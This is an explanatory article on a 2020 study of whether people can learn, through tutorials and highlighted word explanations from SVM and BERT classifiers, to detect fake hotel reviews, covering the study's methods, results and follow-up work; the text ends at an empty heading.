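# "Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?": Teaching People Patterns Learned by Machine Learning Models

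## Fake hotel reviews and the limits of explanations before 2020

In *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?*, Lai, Liu and Tan (2020) asked whether people can learn the patterns a machine learning model has learned from data, and whether they then judge better on their own. All three were at the University of Colorado at the time; Chenhao Tan is now at the University of Chicago.

A machine learning program learns its own rules from examples, in this case a rule for telling genuine hotel reviews from invented ones. A simple program classifies about 86 per cent of such reviews correctly, while people without help mostly score between 50 and 60 per cent, so readers miss something in the wording. Earlier studies had mostly tried to pass on what the model had learned through real-time assistance, which is help from the model that appears on the screen while a person decides. Accuracy had risen little unless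 the screen also showed the model's answer. Lai and colleagues added a short lesson, called a model-driven tutorial, before the task.

### The hotel reviews

Training a program to tell real reviews from fake ones requires reviews already known to be real or fake, and these are scarce. People cannot reliably identify fakes by reading them, because a competent fake looks real. Asking the writers is little better. Ott, Cardie and Hancock (2012), in *Estimating the Prevalence of Deception in Online Review Communities*, list problems with self-reports of deception as well as the inaccuracy of human judges.

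Ott, Choi and colleagues (2011), in *Finding Deceptive Opinion Spam by Any Stretch of the Imagination*, avoided this difficulty by commissioning the fake reviews themselves. They posted 400 writing jobs on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid online tasks. Each worker could write only one review, had at most 30 minutes and was paid one dollar. The instructions asked workers to imagine that they worked in a hotel's marketing department and that their boss wanted a realistic, flattering review written as if by a guest. This produced 20 fake reviews for each of 20 popular Chicago hotels. For the genuine reviews, the researchers started with 6,977 TripAdvisor reviews of the same hotels, kept only five-star reviews in English, and removed those by first-time reviewers, whose posts are more likely to be fake. From the remainder, they selected 400 reviews similar in length to the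 fake ones.

*Negative Deceptive Opinion Spam* (Ott, Cardie and Hancock, 2013) added a matching set of unfavourable reviews, which brought the total to 800 genuine and 800 invented. Lai and colleagues describe all the genuine reviews as coming from TripAdvisor, but according to the catalogue entry *Deceptive Opinion Spam Corpus v1.4* (2022), the 400 negative ones came from six sites, including Expedia and Yelp. The fake reviews are known to be fake because they were written for the collection, but the genuine ones are only presumed genuine. Workers paid a dollar to imagine a hotel stay may also write differently from people who fake reviews for a living.

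People are bad at spotting fake hotel reviews. Ott and colleagues first asked Mechanical Turk workers to judge them, but some workers clicked at random to save time. Three student volunteers then judged 160 reviews each. They got 61.9, 56.9 and 53.1 per cent right, and only the best did significantly better than chance. All three tended to believe the reviews. One called fewer than 12 per cent of them deceptive, although half were. Negative fakes seem slightly easier to catch than positive ones. *Deception detection in text and its relation to the cultural dimension* (2021) reports human accuracy of 61 per cent for negative reviews and 57 per cent for positive ones.

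People also struggle to detect lies outside hotel reviews. *In their own words*, a study of fraud victims, cites a meta-analysis of 206 experiments in which 24,483 judges told lies from truths 54 per cent of the time, recognising 61 per cent of the truths but only 47 per cent of the lies. This is partly because people presume honesty, which is sensible in daily life because most people tell the truth most of the time. Untrained judges also attend to cues unrelated to lying. In *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'* (Meng, Harvey and colleagues, 2025), people were 50.8 per cent accurate at telling real product reviews from ones written by language models. Language models acting as judges did no better, so the machine's advantage on the Chicago reviews does not carry over to every kind of fake review.

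### Classifiers, word weights and highlights

A classifier is a program that sorts items into categories after adjusting itself to examples with known answers. The one at the centre of this story is a linear support vector machine, or linear SVM. It treats a review as a bag of words, ignoring their order, and gives every word in its vocabulary a fixed weight. The sign of the weight shows which way the word points, towards "deceptive" or towards "genuine", and its size shows how strongly. In symbols, the prediction is

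ŷ = sign(w · x + b)

where x records the words in the review, w holds the weights and b is a constant. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that "chicago" counts +2 towards deceptive, "husband" +1 and "bathroom" −1.5. A review with all three words, and no others that matter, scores +1.5 before the constant, and if b is zero the program labels it deceptive. Training consists of finding weights that separate the two groups of examples as well as possible.

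Simple linear models detect fake hotel reviews surprisingly well. In the 2011 study, a linear SVM on single words reached 88.4 per cent accuracy, and the best combination of features reached 89.8 per cent. Lai and colleagues later measured 86.3 per cent for their own linear SVM on the full collection.

In this field, an explanation is a display that connects parts of an input to the model's prediction. For a linear SVM, the weights provide that connection. Lai and colleagues highlight the ten words in a review with the largest weights, ignoring sign. Signed highlights colour these words red if they indicate a deceptive review and green if they indicate a genuine one. Unsigned highlights use a single colour, so they show the reader which words most affect the prediction but not in which direction.

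BERT, a neural language model from 2018, does not allow such a direct reading. It represents each word by numbers that depend on the surrounding words and passes them through many layers of calculation, so no word has one fixed weight. It is the more accurate of the two, at 90.9 per cent on the same test reviews. To get signed highlights from a model of this sort, researchers can use LIME, a method from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*. LIME explains one prediction at a time:

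1. It makes many altered copies of the review by deleting words at random.
2. It runs the complex model on each copy and records the output.
3. It fits a simple linear model to those outputs, counting copies close to the original review more heavily and allowing only a limited number of words.
4. The weights of the simple model become the explanation.

The fitting step finds a simple model g that keeps the sum of π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))² over all copies z small, where f is the complex model and the weight π(z) shrinks as a copy gets further from the original review. The resulting g describes f only near that one review. Ribeiro and colleagues warn that if f is irregular enough, there may be no faithful linear description even there.

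Highlights also depend on the model and the explanation method. Lai, Cai and Tan compared several of each in *Many Faces of Feature Importance* (2019) and found that they can pick very different words as important, with neural networks differing most from older kinds of model. Two models that agree on the label do not always agree more on the important words than two models that disagree. A highlighted word is therefore evidence about one model, as interpreted by one method, and only indirect evidence about fake reviews.

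### Highlights and labels on trial

Lai and Tan (2019), in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, tested how much such displays help. They trained a linear SVM on 80 per cent of the 1,600 reviews, and it classified 87 per cent of the remaining 320 correctly. Mechanical Turk workers each saw three practice reviews with answers, then judged 20 test reviews and earned a bonus for every correct judgement. A separate group of 80 workers used each form of assistance, so nobody carried over what they had learned from one display to another. Lai's doctoral thesis, *Empowering Humans in Human-AI Decision Making* (2022), reprints the study and gives the accuracy of every group.

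| What workers saw beside the review | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 51.1% |
| Two similar reviews, one genuine and one deceptive | 54.4% |
| Unsigned highlights in one shade | 55.9% |
| Unsigned highlights, darker for heavier words | 57.6% |
| Predicted label | 61.9% |
| Predicted label and randomly chosen highlights | 69.3% |
| Predicted label and two similar reviews | 69.7% |
| Predicted label and shaded unsigned highlights | 72.5% |
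| Predicted label and a statement of 87% accuracy | 74.6% |
| *The model alone* | *87.0%* |

Explanations without a label added three to seven percentage points to accuracy, and the gain from similar reviews was small enough to be due to chance. The practice reviews may explain part of the gain from highlights. One was a fake in which the word "my" was highlighted many times, and a worker reported trying "to match the pattern from the example". Lai and Tan suspected that the highlights might not have helped at all without the practice round. They had also deliberately left out the signs, because red and green words nearly give away the model's answer. The weak results therefore apply only to unsigned highlights and leave open how well signed ones would work.

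Showing the predicted label helped much more, but mainly because people followed it. Workers who saw the label with shaded highlights accepted 79.4 per cent of the model's correct predictions and 74.1 per cent of its wrong ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model was right 87 per cent of the time, so about 69 points of the workers' 72.5 per cent accuracy came from accepting correct predictions and only about 3 from overruling wrong ones. Highlighting random words raised accuracy by 7.4 points over the label alone, compared with 10.6 for the real highlights, so most of the benefit came from having highlights of any kind.

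Claims about accuracy had a similar effect. In a further test, Lai and Tan told some workers, falsely, that the model was right only 50 per cent of the time. These workers still followed the model more often, and so did better, than those who saw the label with no claim about accuracy. Adding that this meant "5 out of 10 times" removed the effect.

Lai and Tan describe a trade-off between accuracy and human agency, meaning how much of the decision the person makes. At one end of their scale people decide alone, and at the other the machine decides without them. Accuracy rose as the displays moved towards the machine's end. No group came near the model's 87 per cent, so accuracy alone gives little reason to keep people involved. Lai and Tan's case for keeping people in charge is legal and ethical. They argue that a government should not have a program that automatically blocks what citizens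 may read, and the Wisconsin Supreme Court has ruled that a risk score from a program should not determine the severity of a criminal sentence. One remedy they proposed was a tutorial to teach people how to read the explanations.

### Emulating and discovering

Lai and colleagues cite another study in which explanations did not help people, this time in predicting whether someone earns more than 50,000 dollars a year. To account for such results, they distinguish two uses of a model. In the emulating mode, a model learns to copy a human ability, such as naming the objects in photographs, from labels that people supply. In the discovering mode, the labels come from events in the world, such as whether a defendant released on bail committed a crime or whether the writer of a review ever stayed at the hotel. A model can then find patterns that people overlook, do not know or would not expect.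 They treat the two modes as ends of a continuum, since a novice may still discover something new from a model that emulates an expert.

*Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* (2022), from Tan's research group, later formalized the distinction. In an emulation task, a person's idea of the boundary between categories matches the true boundary, while in a discovery task, such as detecting deceptive reviews, the two can differ.

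Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME on a classifier that told Christian from atheist newsgroup posts with 94 per cent accuracy, and found that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host". Readers can see at once that the classifier is unsound because they already know that these words have nothing to do with religion. Someone trying to spot fake hotel reviews does not know what a good reason would look like, so a strange highlighted word could be either an accident of the data or a real clue. A plausible explanation from a person is not much of a safeguard either, and *On the Diversity and Limits of Human Explanations* (2021) points out that people readily give explanations even for incorrect labels.

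"Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?" uses the city's name as its example. One invented review in the collection thanks the hotel for making Chicago "a wonderful stay". Among the ten words that matter most to the linear SVM, "chicago", "my" and "will" appear in red, and "on", "that" and "very" in green. The city's name looks harmless to most readers, since every hotel in the collection is in Chicago. Lai and colleagues explain that people who only imagine a stay are more likely to name the city than specific places. This fits what Ott and colleagues had found in 2011, when "chicago" was the strongest sign of a fake in their best model, while "floor", "bathroom" and "small" pointed to genuine reviews. They took this to mean that liars have trouble inventing spatial detail.

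Knowing the research on lying would not always have helped either. Earlier studies had linked deception to less use of "I", but the invented hotel reviews use it more, perhaps because the writers wanted to stress that they had been there. The reason for the "Chicago" cue is also an interpretation, which the 2020 experiments did not test, and later work has examined how far the cue holds outside this collection. Still, a reader could remember the reason and apply it to a new review. Highlighting a word in red does not give readers this reason, so Lai and colleagues moved part of the explanation into a lesson before the task.

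## How the tutorials were made

Lai and colleagues split each session into a training phase, in which people took the tutorial, and a prediction phase, in which they judged 20 new reviews. The tutorials had to be short because Mechanical Turk workers were meant to finish the whole session within 30 minutes. Each worker earned $2.50, plus five cents for each correct judgement in the prediction phase.

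### One session from start to finish

After reading an explanation of the task and a consent form, workers answered a few attention-check questions about the purpose of the study, whether an AI had written the deceptive reviews (it had not), the colour of a highlighted word and what the training would involve. The colour question also screened out people who could not tell red from green, since they could not use signed highlights. Anyone who failed the checks could not continue.

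In the example-based tutorials, workers then went through ten reviews from the model's training data, one at a time. For each review, they chose "genuine" or "deceptive" without help, then saw the true label, the model's label and the signed highlights, with darker shades for words with larger weights and a sentence listing the red words and the green words. Workers who marked the invented review about a wonderful stay in Chicago as genuine were told "You are wrong. The review is deceptive", and then that the AI was right. The "Continue" button stayed inactive for ten seconds so that workers could not click straight through.

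In the prediction phase, each worker judged 20 reviews drawn at random from the 320 not used to train the model. In an exit survey, workers then estimated how many answers they had got right, gave their age, gender and education, and reported how often they wrote reviews or relied on them when buying. Those who had taken a tutorial also said whether it had helped, and how.

Example tutorials of this kind teach through both the highlights and the correct answer given after each judgement. People can learn from the answers alone (outcome feedback), but no group in the study saw ten reviews with answers and no highlights. A comparison with untrained workers therefore can't establish how much people learned from the model and how much they learned through practice.

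The model also happened to classify all ten examples correctly, as they came from its training data, on which it did better than on new reviews. Workers therefore never saw it make a mistake during the tutorial, although it was wrong on about one in seven test reviews. This matters little when people then judge reviews alone, but more when they can still see the model's help.

### The five tutorials

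Lai and colleagues compared five tutorials. The last column of the table shows the sum of the button timers, which doesn't include the extra time spent reading and guessing.

| Tutorial | What people saw | Minimum time |
|---|---|---|
| Guidelines | Six written rules | 30 seconds |
| Random examples | Ten reviews drawn at random | 100 seconds |
| SP-LIME examples | Ten reviews that together cover many important words | 100 seconds |
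| Spaced-repetition examples | Ten reviews in which important words come back after a gap | 100 seconds |
| Guidelines with spaced repetition | The rules, the ten spaced-repetition reviews, then the rules again | 130 seconds |

The guidelines follow the usual route of science communication, in which researchers study a model and write down what they found in plain language. Lai and colleagues paraphrased three papers: Ott and colleagues' 2011 study of positive reviews, their 2013 study of negative ones, and Li, Ott and colleagues (2014), in *Towards a General Rule for Identifying Deceptive Opinion Spam*. Three of the six rules, slightly shortened, are:

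- Deceptive reviews tend to focus on things outside the hotel, such as a husband, business or a vacation.
- Genuine reviews tend to be more concrete, especially about space, with words such as "small", "bathroom" and "location".
- Deceptive reviews tend to contain more superlatives, such as "cleanest" and "worst".

The others concern emotional language, verbs and pre-determiners, which are words like the "what" in "what a lovely day!".

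Some of these rules have stronger evidence than others. The rule about pre-determiners agrees with earlier research on imaginative writing, but in the 2011 study a classifier that used only parts of speech gave pre-determiners a small weight towards genuine reviews. The rule about space fits the fake reviews in this collection because their writers imagined the stays. Li and colleagues also collected fake reviews from hotel employees, who know the rooms, and concluded that missing spatial detail is not a universal sign of deception.

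None of the six rules in the guidelines mentions the name of the city or the words "I" and "my", although all three were among the strongest signs of a fake review in Ott and colleagues' best model. Li and colleagues suggested that overuse of "I" and similar words might be one of the more robust cues. The rule about concrete language comes closest to explaining why "Chicago" is suspicious, but someone who read only the guidelines would have had to make that connection themselves.

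### Choosing the ten examples

A program can pick examples from the training data, whereas researchers have to write guidelines themselves. To choose ten of the 1,280 examples, Lai and colleagues used SP-LIME, a method Ribeiro and colleagues had proposed for giving people an overall impression of a model from a few explained predictions. SP-LIME takes a budget B, the number of explanations someone is willing to look at, which Lai and colleagues set to 10.

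The method first measures how important each word is across the whole training set. Let W_ij be the importance of word j in review i, set to zero if the word is not among the ten highlighted words of that review. The overall importance of the word is

I_j = √(Σ_i W_ij)

where the sum runs over all training reviews. For a linear SVM, with its fixed weights, I_j depends on the size of the word's weight and on how many reviews have the word highlighted. With invented numbers, a word of weight 0.09 that is highlighted in 100 reviews has an importance of √9 = 3. If it were highlighted in 400 reviews, its importance would be 6.

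SP-LIME then looks for the set S of at most ten reviews that maximises

Σ_j 1[word j is highlighted in at least one review in S] · I_j

The bracket equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Each word counts only once, so a review adds nothing if all its highlighted words have already appeared.

There was some evidence that this kind of selection helps people. Ribeiro and colleagues had asked Mechanical Turk workers which of two classifiers would do better in the real world, and they chose correctly much more often after seeing explanations selected this way than after seeing random ones. But Lai and colleagues wanted people to make the predictions themselves rather than judge a model, and they knew of no earlier experiment that had tested example tutorials for that purpose.

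Seeing a word once may not be enough to remember it. Research on education has found that people retain material better when it comes back after a delay, a technique known as spaced repetition. Lai and colleagues built this into a new formula, which maximises

Σ_j U_j · I_j, with U_j = 1 if (last place of word j) − (first place of word j) ≥ 3, and U_j = 0 otherwise

The places are positions in the tutorial, from 1 to 10. A word now counts only if its first and last highlighted appearances are at least three places apart. Here is how the two formulas treat a tutorial with three important words, again with invented numbers:

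| Word | Importance I_j | Places | Last minus first | Added by SP-LIME | Added by spaced repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "chicago" | 3 | 1 and 5 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| "husband" | 2 | 2 and 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| "bathroom" | 1 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **Total** | | | | **6** | **3** |

The order of the reviews affects spaced repetition but not SP-LIME. If the second review containing "husband" moved from position 3 to position 6, the word would count toward the total, which would rise from 3 to 5.

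Repeating words leaves room for fewer different ones. Ten reviews with ten highlights each can show 100 different words under SP-LIME, but at most 50 can count under spaced repetition because each must appear twice. Whether this tradeoff is good depends on how much people forget between the tutorial and the test. Lai and colleagues cite the benefit of spacing for long-term retention in particular, but their prediction phase directly followed the tutorial, so that benefit had little chance to appear.

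### Searching for the best set

There are about 3 × 10²⁴ ways to choose ten reviews from 1,280, far too many to check. The usual shortcut is a greedy algorithm, which starts with an empty set and keeps adding whichever review raises the score most. For SP-LIME, the greedy set is guaranteed to reach at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, of the best possible score.

The guarantee depends on diminishing returns, which mathematicians call submodularity. Adding a review to a small set must raise the score by at least as much as adding it to a larger set that contains the small one. SP-LIME meets this condition, because a review can only lose new words to offer as the set grows. Its score also starts at zero and never falls when a review is added. The proof in *The greedy algorithm for monotone submodular maximization* (2015) then goes roughly as follows for ten reviews:

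1. At any stage there is a gap between the current score and the best possible score.
2. Adding all ten reviews of the best set at once would close the gap.
3. With diminishing returns, the gains from adding each of those ten separately must sum to at least the whole gap, so at least one of them closes a tenth of it.
4. The greedy algorithm picks the review with the largest gain, so it also closes at least a tenth.
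5. After ten picks, at most 0.9¹⁰ of the original gap is left, which is about 35 per cent.

This gives a score of at least 65 per cent of the best possible for ten reviews, and at least 63 per cent for any number of reviews.

The argument does not carry over to spaced repetition. Suppose "chicago" has an importance of 3 and is highlighted in a review. If that review comes first in the tutorial, it adds nothing for "chicago", because one appearance does not count. If it comes fourth, after an opening review that also highlights "chicago", it adds 3. The review adds more to the longer list, which is the opposite of diminishing returns. *Submodular Optimization Problems and Greedy Strategies* (Liu, Chong and colleagues, 2019) defines the condition for ordered lists as well as for sets, and the formula does not meet that version either.

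A plain greedy search would also have no basis for choosing the first three reviews. No word can appear twice, three places apart, until the fourth review, so every choice for the first three places scores zero. The fourth pick could then gain only from words it shares with the first review, which would have been chosen arbitrarily.

This is an inference from the formula. Lai and colleagues state the guarantee only for SP-LIME and do not discuss whether it holds for their own method. Without the guarantee, their ten reviews could have been a poor choice, but this does not show that they were. Liu and colleagues point out that greedy selection can perform arbitrarily badly on problems without the right structure.

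The fifth tutorial showed the guidelines for 15 seconds both before and after the spaced-repetition examples. Lai and colleagues did not try the guidelines with SP-LIME examples, because they expected spaced repetition to work better.

### Interviews with 16 students

Before the large experiments, Lai and colleagues watched people use the tutorials. They recruited 16 engineering graduate students (13 men and 3 women, most in computer science) through their department's mailing lists. Four students took each tutorial except the random examples, which this study did not include. The students then judged 20 test reviews. During both the tutorial and the test, they explained their reasoning aloud before answering, in the form "I think the review is … because …". The researchers then interviewed them.

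All eight students who had seen the guidelines, alone or with examples, remembered a couple of the rules and applied them. One called a review deceptive "based on rule No. one and No. three, if I remembered them correctly". But the four who had seen only the guidelines all felt there were too many to remember, and students wanted to be able to look at them while judging reviews.

Of the 12 students who had seen selected examples, seven matched words they had memorised. One summed up the lesson as "My husband is deceptive, I is deceptive, Chicago is deceptive". A few got further and arrived at ideas close to the guidelines without having read them, for example that a review "didn't have anything specific to offer". Others made up their own theories. One decided that nobody would take the time to write a genuine review of more than five lines.

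All 12 students were confused about why the words were highlighted, and they invented reasons to make the words easier to remember. The student who had memorised the list could not "find a rhyme or reason for those words being genuine or deceptive". Four of the 12 had also read the guidelines and were still confused, which is less surprising given that the guidelines leave out "Chicago" and "my". The interviews cannot show which tutorial teaches best, because there were only four students per tutorial and nearly all were used to computers, but it is unlikely to be chance that all 12 had the same complaint.

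One simpler problem was that students who had skipped the instructions thought a computer might have written the deceptive reviews. Halfway through the session, one was still wondering whether he was looking for machine-written text or for people who lied. Lai and colleagues had started with a single attention check, and in response they added three more, covering the definition of a deceptive review, the highlight colours and the training procedure. They also let workers confirm their answers before submitting, whereas the old form had disqualified people at the first wrong click.

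The examples also changed. Workers now had to guess before they saw the labels and highlights, which then stayed on the screen for at least ten seconds. Lai and colleagues provided the requested guidelines during the prediction phase only in parts of their second experiment. They did not add a reason for each highlighted word, though all 12 students had wanted one. They later wrote that such reasons are hard to generate automatically, and suggested asking people to propose their own and test them against the model.

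## What the three experiments of 2020 found

Lai and colleagues ran three experiments on Mechanical Turk, each with 480 workers randomly assigned to six groups of 80. Workers had to be in the United States, have completed at least 50 tasks and have had 99 per cent of their work approved, and nobody could take part twice. Each worker judged 20 of the 320 test reviews, so each group produced five judgements of every review.

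They also registered 13 hypotheses on AsPredicted, a website where researchers record their predictions in advance so that they cannot change them to fit the results. The first two experiments used only the linear SVM (86.3 per cent accurate), and the third added BERT (90.9 per cent).

### Judging alone after a tutorial

In the first experiment, five groups each took one of the tutorials and a control group had no training. All six then judged reviews with no help on the screen, so this experiment is the main test of how well people perform on their own. Lai's thesis gives the exact figures for each group.

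| Tutorial | Accuracy | Called it useful | Average session |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 54.6% | – | 10.0 min |
| Guidelines | 60.4% | 80.0% | 14.5 min |
| Random examples | 60.9% | 61.3% | 17.9 min |
| SP-LIME examples | 57.8% | 72.5% | 18.1 min |
| Spaced-repetition examples | 57.9% | 65.0% | 19.4 min |
| Guidelines with spaced repetition | 59.2% | 90.0% | 18.6 min |
| *The linear SVM alone* | *86.3%* | | |

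Every trained group did better than the control group, but the difference was statistically significant only for guidelines (p = 0.02) and random examples (p = 0.007). The p-value for the combined tutorial was 0.10. These values come from Tukey's test, which requires a larger difference for significance than an ordinary comparison of two groups because six groups form 15 pairs, and some pairs will differ by chance.

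No tutorial did significantly better than another. Lai and colleagues had predicted that examples would beat guidelines, that selected examples would beat random ones, that spaced repetition would beat SP-LIME and that the combined tutorial would do best. None of these predictions was confirmed, and participants who saw random examples scored highest.

The gains from training were small. Workers who read the guidelines got about 12 of 20 reviews right, compared with 11 in the control group. The SVM was 31.7 percentage points ahead of untrained workers, and the guidelines closed 18 per cent of that gap. Yet 73.8 per cent of the 400 trained workers called their tutorial useful. The tutorial with random examples got the lowest rating but the best results.

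Lai and colleagues concluded that the tutorials were "similarly effective", which is a stronger conclusion than their test supports. The effect size they report implies that scores within a group typically varied by about 11 points around the average. With 80 people in each group, two groups had to differ by roughly five points for the difference to be significant under Tukey's test. The largest difference between any two tutorials was 3.1 points. A real difference of that size would matter, since it is about half of what the best tutorial added, but an experiment with groups this small would usually fail to detect it.

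It is also unclear what the workers learned. In the example tutorials, practice and outcome feedback could have helped as much as the highlights. Seeing the answers for ten reviews could also have taught workers that fakes are common, which might correct people's habit of believing most of what they read. The guidelines are better evidence that knowledge passed from the models to people, because workers who read them had neither practice nor outcome feedback. But researchers had to write the guidelines after studying the models, so they don't show that a program can produce a useful lesson by itself.

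### Adding help during the test

Lai and colleagues suspected that workers could not remember all the patterns after such a short lesson. In the second experiment, they varied the real-time assistance but gave everyone the same tutorial. They chose guidelines with spaced repetition because workers had rated that tutorial highest.

| Help on the screen, after the tutorial | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 60.4% |
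| Unsigned highlights | 57.8% |
| Signed highlights | 70.7% |
| Signed highlights and predicted label | 72.3% |
| Signed highlights, label and guidelines | 70.5% |
| Signed highlights, label, guidelines and a statement of 86% accuracy | 74.0% |
| *The linear SVM alone* | *86.3%* |

The group without help repeated a condition from the first experiment and scored 60.4 per cent, close to the earlier 59.2 per cent. Unsigned highlights did not improve on this, even though the tutorial had shown workers which words suggested a genuine review and which a deceptive one. Signed highlights raised accuracy by about ten points. Adding the label, the guidelines and the accuracy statement raised it by at most another 3.3 points, and none of these results differed significantly from signed highlights alone.

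Adding the predicted label to signed highlights helped little, because the highlights already show the largest weights in the SVM's sum and so reveal most of its answer. In the review about a wonderful stay in Chicago, seven of the ten highlighted words are red. A reader who picks the more common colour, giving darker words more weight, is roughly repeating the model's calculation. Lai and Tan had left the signs out in 2019 because they reveal so much of the model's answer.

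Lai and colleagues see the result as good for human agency, since people could do about as well without being told the model's answer. That is true if workers weighed the coloured words against what they knew about hotel reviews. But if they mostly counted colours, they were following the model much as they would follow a label, with more effort. We can't tell from the accuracy figures which they did, and Lai and colleagues measured how often workers followed the model only in the three groups that saw its label.

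Workers in those three groups were not good at telling when to overrule the model. Workers given signed highlights and the label accepted 77.5 per cent of the model's correct predictions and 61.1 per cent of its wrong ones, so in an average set of 20 reviews they rejected about four correct predictions and caught one mistake. Those also given the guidelines and the accuracy statement accepted 80.7 per cent of the correct predictions but 70.5 per cent of the wrong ones. This group had the highest accuracy because it followed the model more often, and the model was usually right.

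Still, workers followed correct predictions significantly more often than wrong ones. The difference was about 16 percentage points with signed highlights and the label, compared with about 5 in Lai and Tan's 2019 study, which used unsigned highlights. Either the tutorial or the colours may have helped people notice mistakes. With colours, people can see that a review with five red and five green words is hard to classify.

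In the four groups with signed highlights, 26 of 320 people (8.1 per cent) beat the model on the 20 reviews they judged, compared with 2 of 480 in the first experiment. Lai and colleagues take this as a sign that people and AI together might outperform AI alone. But with only 20 reviews per person, luck could explain most of these wins. Someone who is right 72 per cent of the time, about the average for these groups, would beat a model that is right 86.3 per cent of the time in about 9 per cent of such tests if the two made mistakes independently, and in about 5 per cent if the person followed the model as often as these workers did.

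Everyone in the second experiment had taken the tutorial, so the results cannot show how much it added to the effect of the highlights. The best group's accuracy was 74.0 per cent, no better than the 74.6 per cent Lai and Tan recorded in 2019 for workers who saw the model's predicted label and a statement of its accuracy after only three practice reviews.

### Simple and complex models

In the third experiment, half of the workers took a tutorial and the other half went straight to the test. Everyone saw highlights during the test, from one of three sources: the SVM's word weights, LIME applied to BERT, or BERT's attention. Attention values are numbers inside BERT that determine how much each word contributes to its representation of the text. They range from 0 to 1, so these highlights had to be unsigned.

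The tutorials used spaced-repetition examples without the guidelines, because the guidelines came from papers about linear models. Each group's examples matched the highlights it would see later.

| Source of highlights | Type | No tutorial | Tutorial | Gain | Called it useful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM | Signed | 64.1% | 72.8% | 8.7 points | 85.0% |
| BERT with LIME | Signed | 59.2% | 64.9% | 5.7 points | 57.5% |
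| BERT attention | Unsigned | 54.1% | 58.2% | 4.1 points | 47.5% |

This time all the predictions held. Trained workers did better than untrained ones, highlights from the SVM worked better than those from BERT, and LIME worked better than attention. Although BERT was 4.6 points more accurate than the SVM, trained workers who saw BERT's signed highlights scored 7.9 points lower than those who saw the SVM's.

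The likely reason is that the SVM's highlights are consistent. A worker who sees "chicago" in red during an SVM tutorial will see it in the same red during the test. With BERT and LIME, the same word can be highlighted in one review but not in the next, which makes it hard to learn a rule from ten examples.

Lai and colleagues had reason to expect this from *Many Faces of Feature Importance*, which found that the important words of neural models varied more from text to text than those of an SVM. For BERT on the hotel reviews, the words chosen by different explanation methods overlapped little more than random selections would. Lai and colleagues ended that paper by asking whether people would do better with a model that relied on a more concentrated set of words. The 2020 result fits that idea, but the SVM and BERT differ in many other ways, and the experiment did not isolate consistency.

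The attention highlights were at a further disadvantage because they had no signs. Untrained workers who saw them scored 54.1 per cent, about the same as the control group in the first experiment, which saw no highlights. Unsigned highlights from the SVM had not helped in the second experiment either. The poor result for attention may therefore be mostly due to the missing signs, although researchers dispute whether attention values explain a model's predictions. Comparing the SVM with LIME is fairer, since both gave signed highlights.

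The highlights stayed on the screen throughout the test, so the scores do not by themselves show that people learn more from simple models. Even without a tutorial, workers did 4.9 points better with the SVM's highlights than with LIME's, so much of the SVM's advantage came from better help during the test. The tutorial added 3 points more for the SVM than for LIME, but Lai and colleagues report no significance test for that difference. They also did not test the BERT tutorials on people who then judged reviews without help from a model.

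Comparing the first and third experiments suggests that the tutorial's ten examples were better at teaching people how to use the highlights than how to judge reviews without them. Spaced-repetition examples alone raised accuracy from 54.6 to 57.9 per cent, and signed SVM highlights alone raised it to 64.1 per cent. If the two effects simply added up, people with both would have scored about 67 per cent, but they scored 72.8. The groups come from separate experiments, so this is only suggestive. Workers were also more likely to call the same tutorial useful when the highlights stayed (85 per cent) than when they had to judge alone afterwards (65 per cent).

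### Limits and recommendations

All the tests came straight after the tutorial, so the experiments cannot show whether people remembered anything the next day, or whether spaced repetition would have helped by then.

The test reviews were about the same 20 Chicago hotels as the training reviews, and Lai and colleagues had divided the collection at random. This favours the model and anyone who memorises its words, because "chicago" is as good a clue in the test as in the tutorial. Lai and colleagues point out that a guest reviewing a New York hotel might mention Chicago to compare the two cities. Someone who knows why the word is suspicious in the original collection could see that the reason no longer applies, while the SVM would still count it as a sign of a fake. The researchers therefore think that people might contribute more when new cases differ from the training data. But a person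 who has only memorised the word, as some of the students in the interviews had, would make the same mistake as the model.

Lai and colleagues also acknowledge that US Mechanical Turk workers may not represent the general population. In the first experiment, more than half were between 26 and 40, and more than half had at least a bachelor's degree. Accuracy did not differ consistently by age, gender, education or how often people wrote reviews, though some of these subgroups were very small. Detecting deception may also be too hard to teach in a few minutes. Results could differ for images, because Lai and colleagues think interpreting them depends more on basic vision and less on culture and life experience.

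The paper's main recommendation is that tutorials should help people work out why a word matters. Many workers made the same complaint as the interviewed students, and one wrote, "I could not understand why words were chosen for the reason". The first experiment offers some indirect support, since the guidelines, which describe general tendencies rather than list words, did as well as any set of examples and took less time. However, none of the tutorials gave a reason for each highlighted word, so the experiments did not test whether reasons would raise accuracy.

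"Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?" also suggests that tutorials show where a model fails. Workers never saw the SVM make a mistake during the tutorial, and they later accepted most of its wrong predictions. A tutorial could include reviews from outside the training data that the model got wrong, so that people learn what its mistakes look like.

Finally, Lai and colleagues suggest replacing fixed highlights with interactive explanations. A reader could ask how important any word is, or add and remove words and watch the prediction change. Someone who suspects that "chicago" matters only because the reviewer never names a street could add a street name. With an SVM, this might change the prediction but not the weight of "chicago", because each word's weight stays the same whatever else the review contains. The reader would learn that the model's weight for "chicago" doesn't depend on whether the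 review names a street. The group built an interface of this kind for its next study, *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations* (2021), and tested it partly on cases unlike the training data.

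## Later attempts to teach people what models have learned, 2021 to 2026

In *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, Liu, Lai and Tan tested their interactive interface on tasks other than hotel reviews. Participants predicted whether defendants would reoffend or break the terms of their release, or guessed people's professions from short biographies. They first worked through five or six examples chosen by SP-LIME, then took a test with the model's help on the screen. In the interactive version, they could change a defendant's age or delete a word from a biography and see whether the prediction changed.

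Half of the test cases differed from the training data. In one task, the model had learned only from defendants aged 25 or over, and half of the test cases were younger. The model's accuracy on defendants fell by about 10 percentage points on unfamiliar cases, and people working with its help occasionally did slightly better than the model on those cases. Interactive explanations did not reliably raise accuracy. Participants tended to find them more useful than static ones, but those who used them were also more likely to fixate on age and race and made more mistakes when they disagreed with the model.

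### Hotel reviews again

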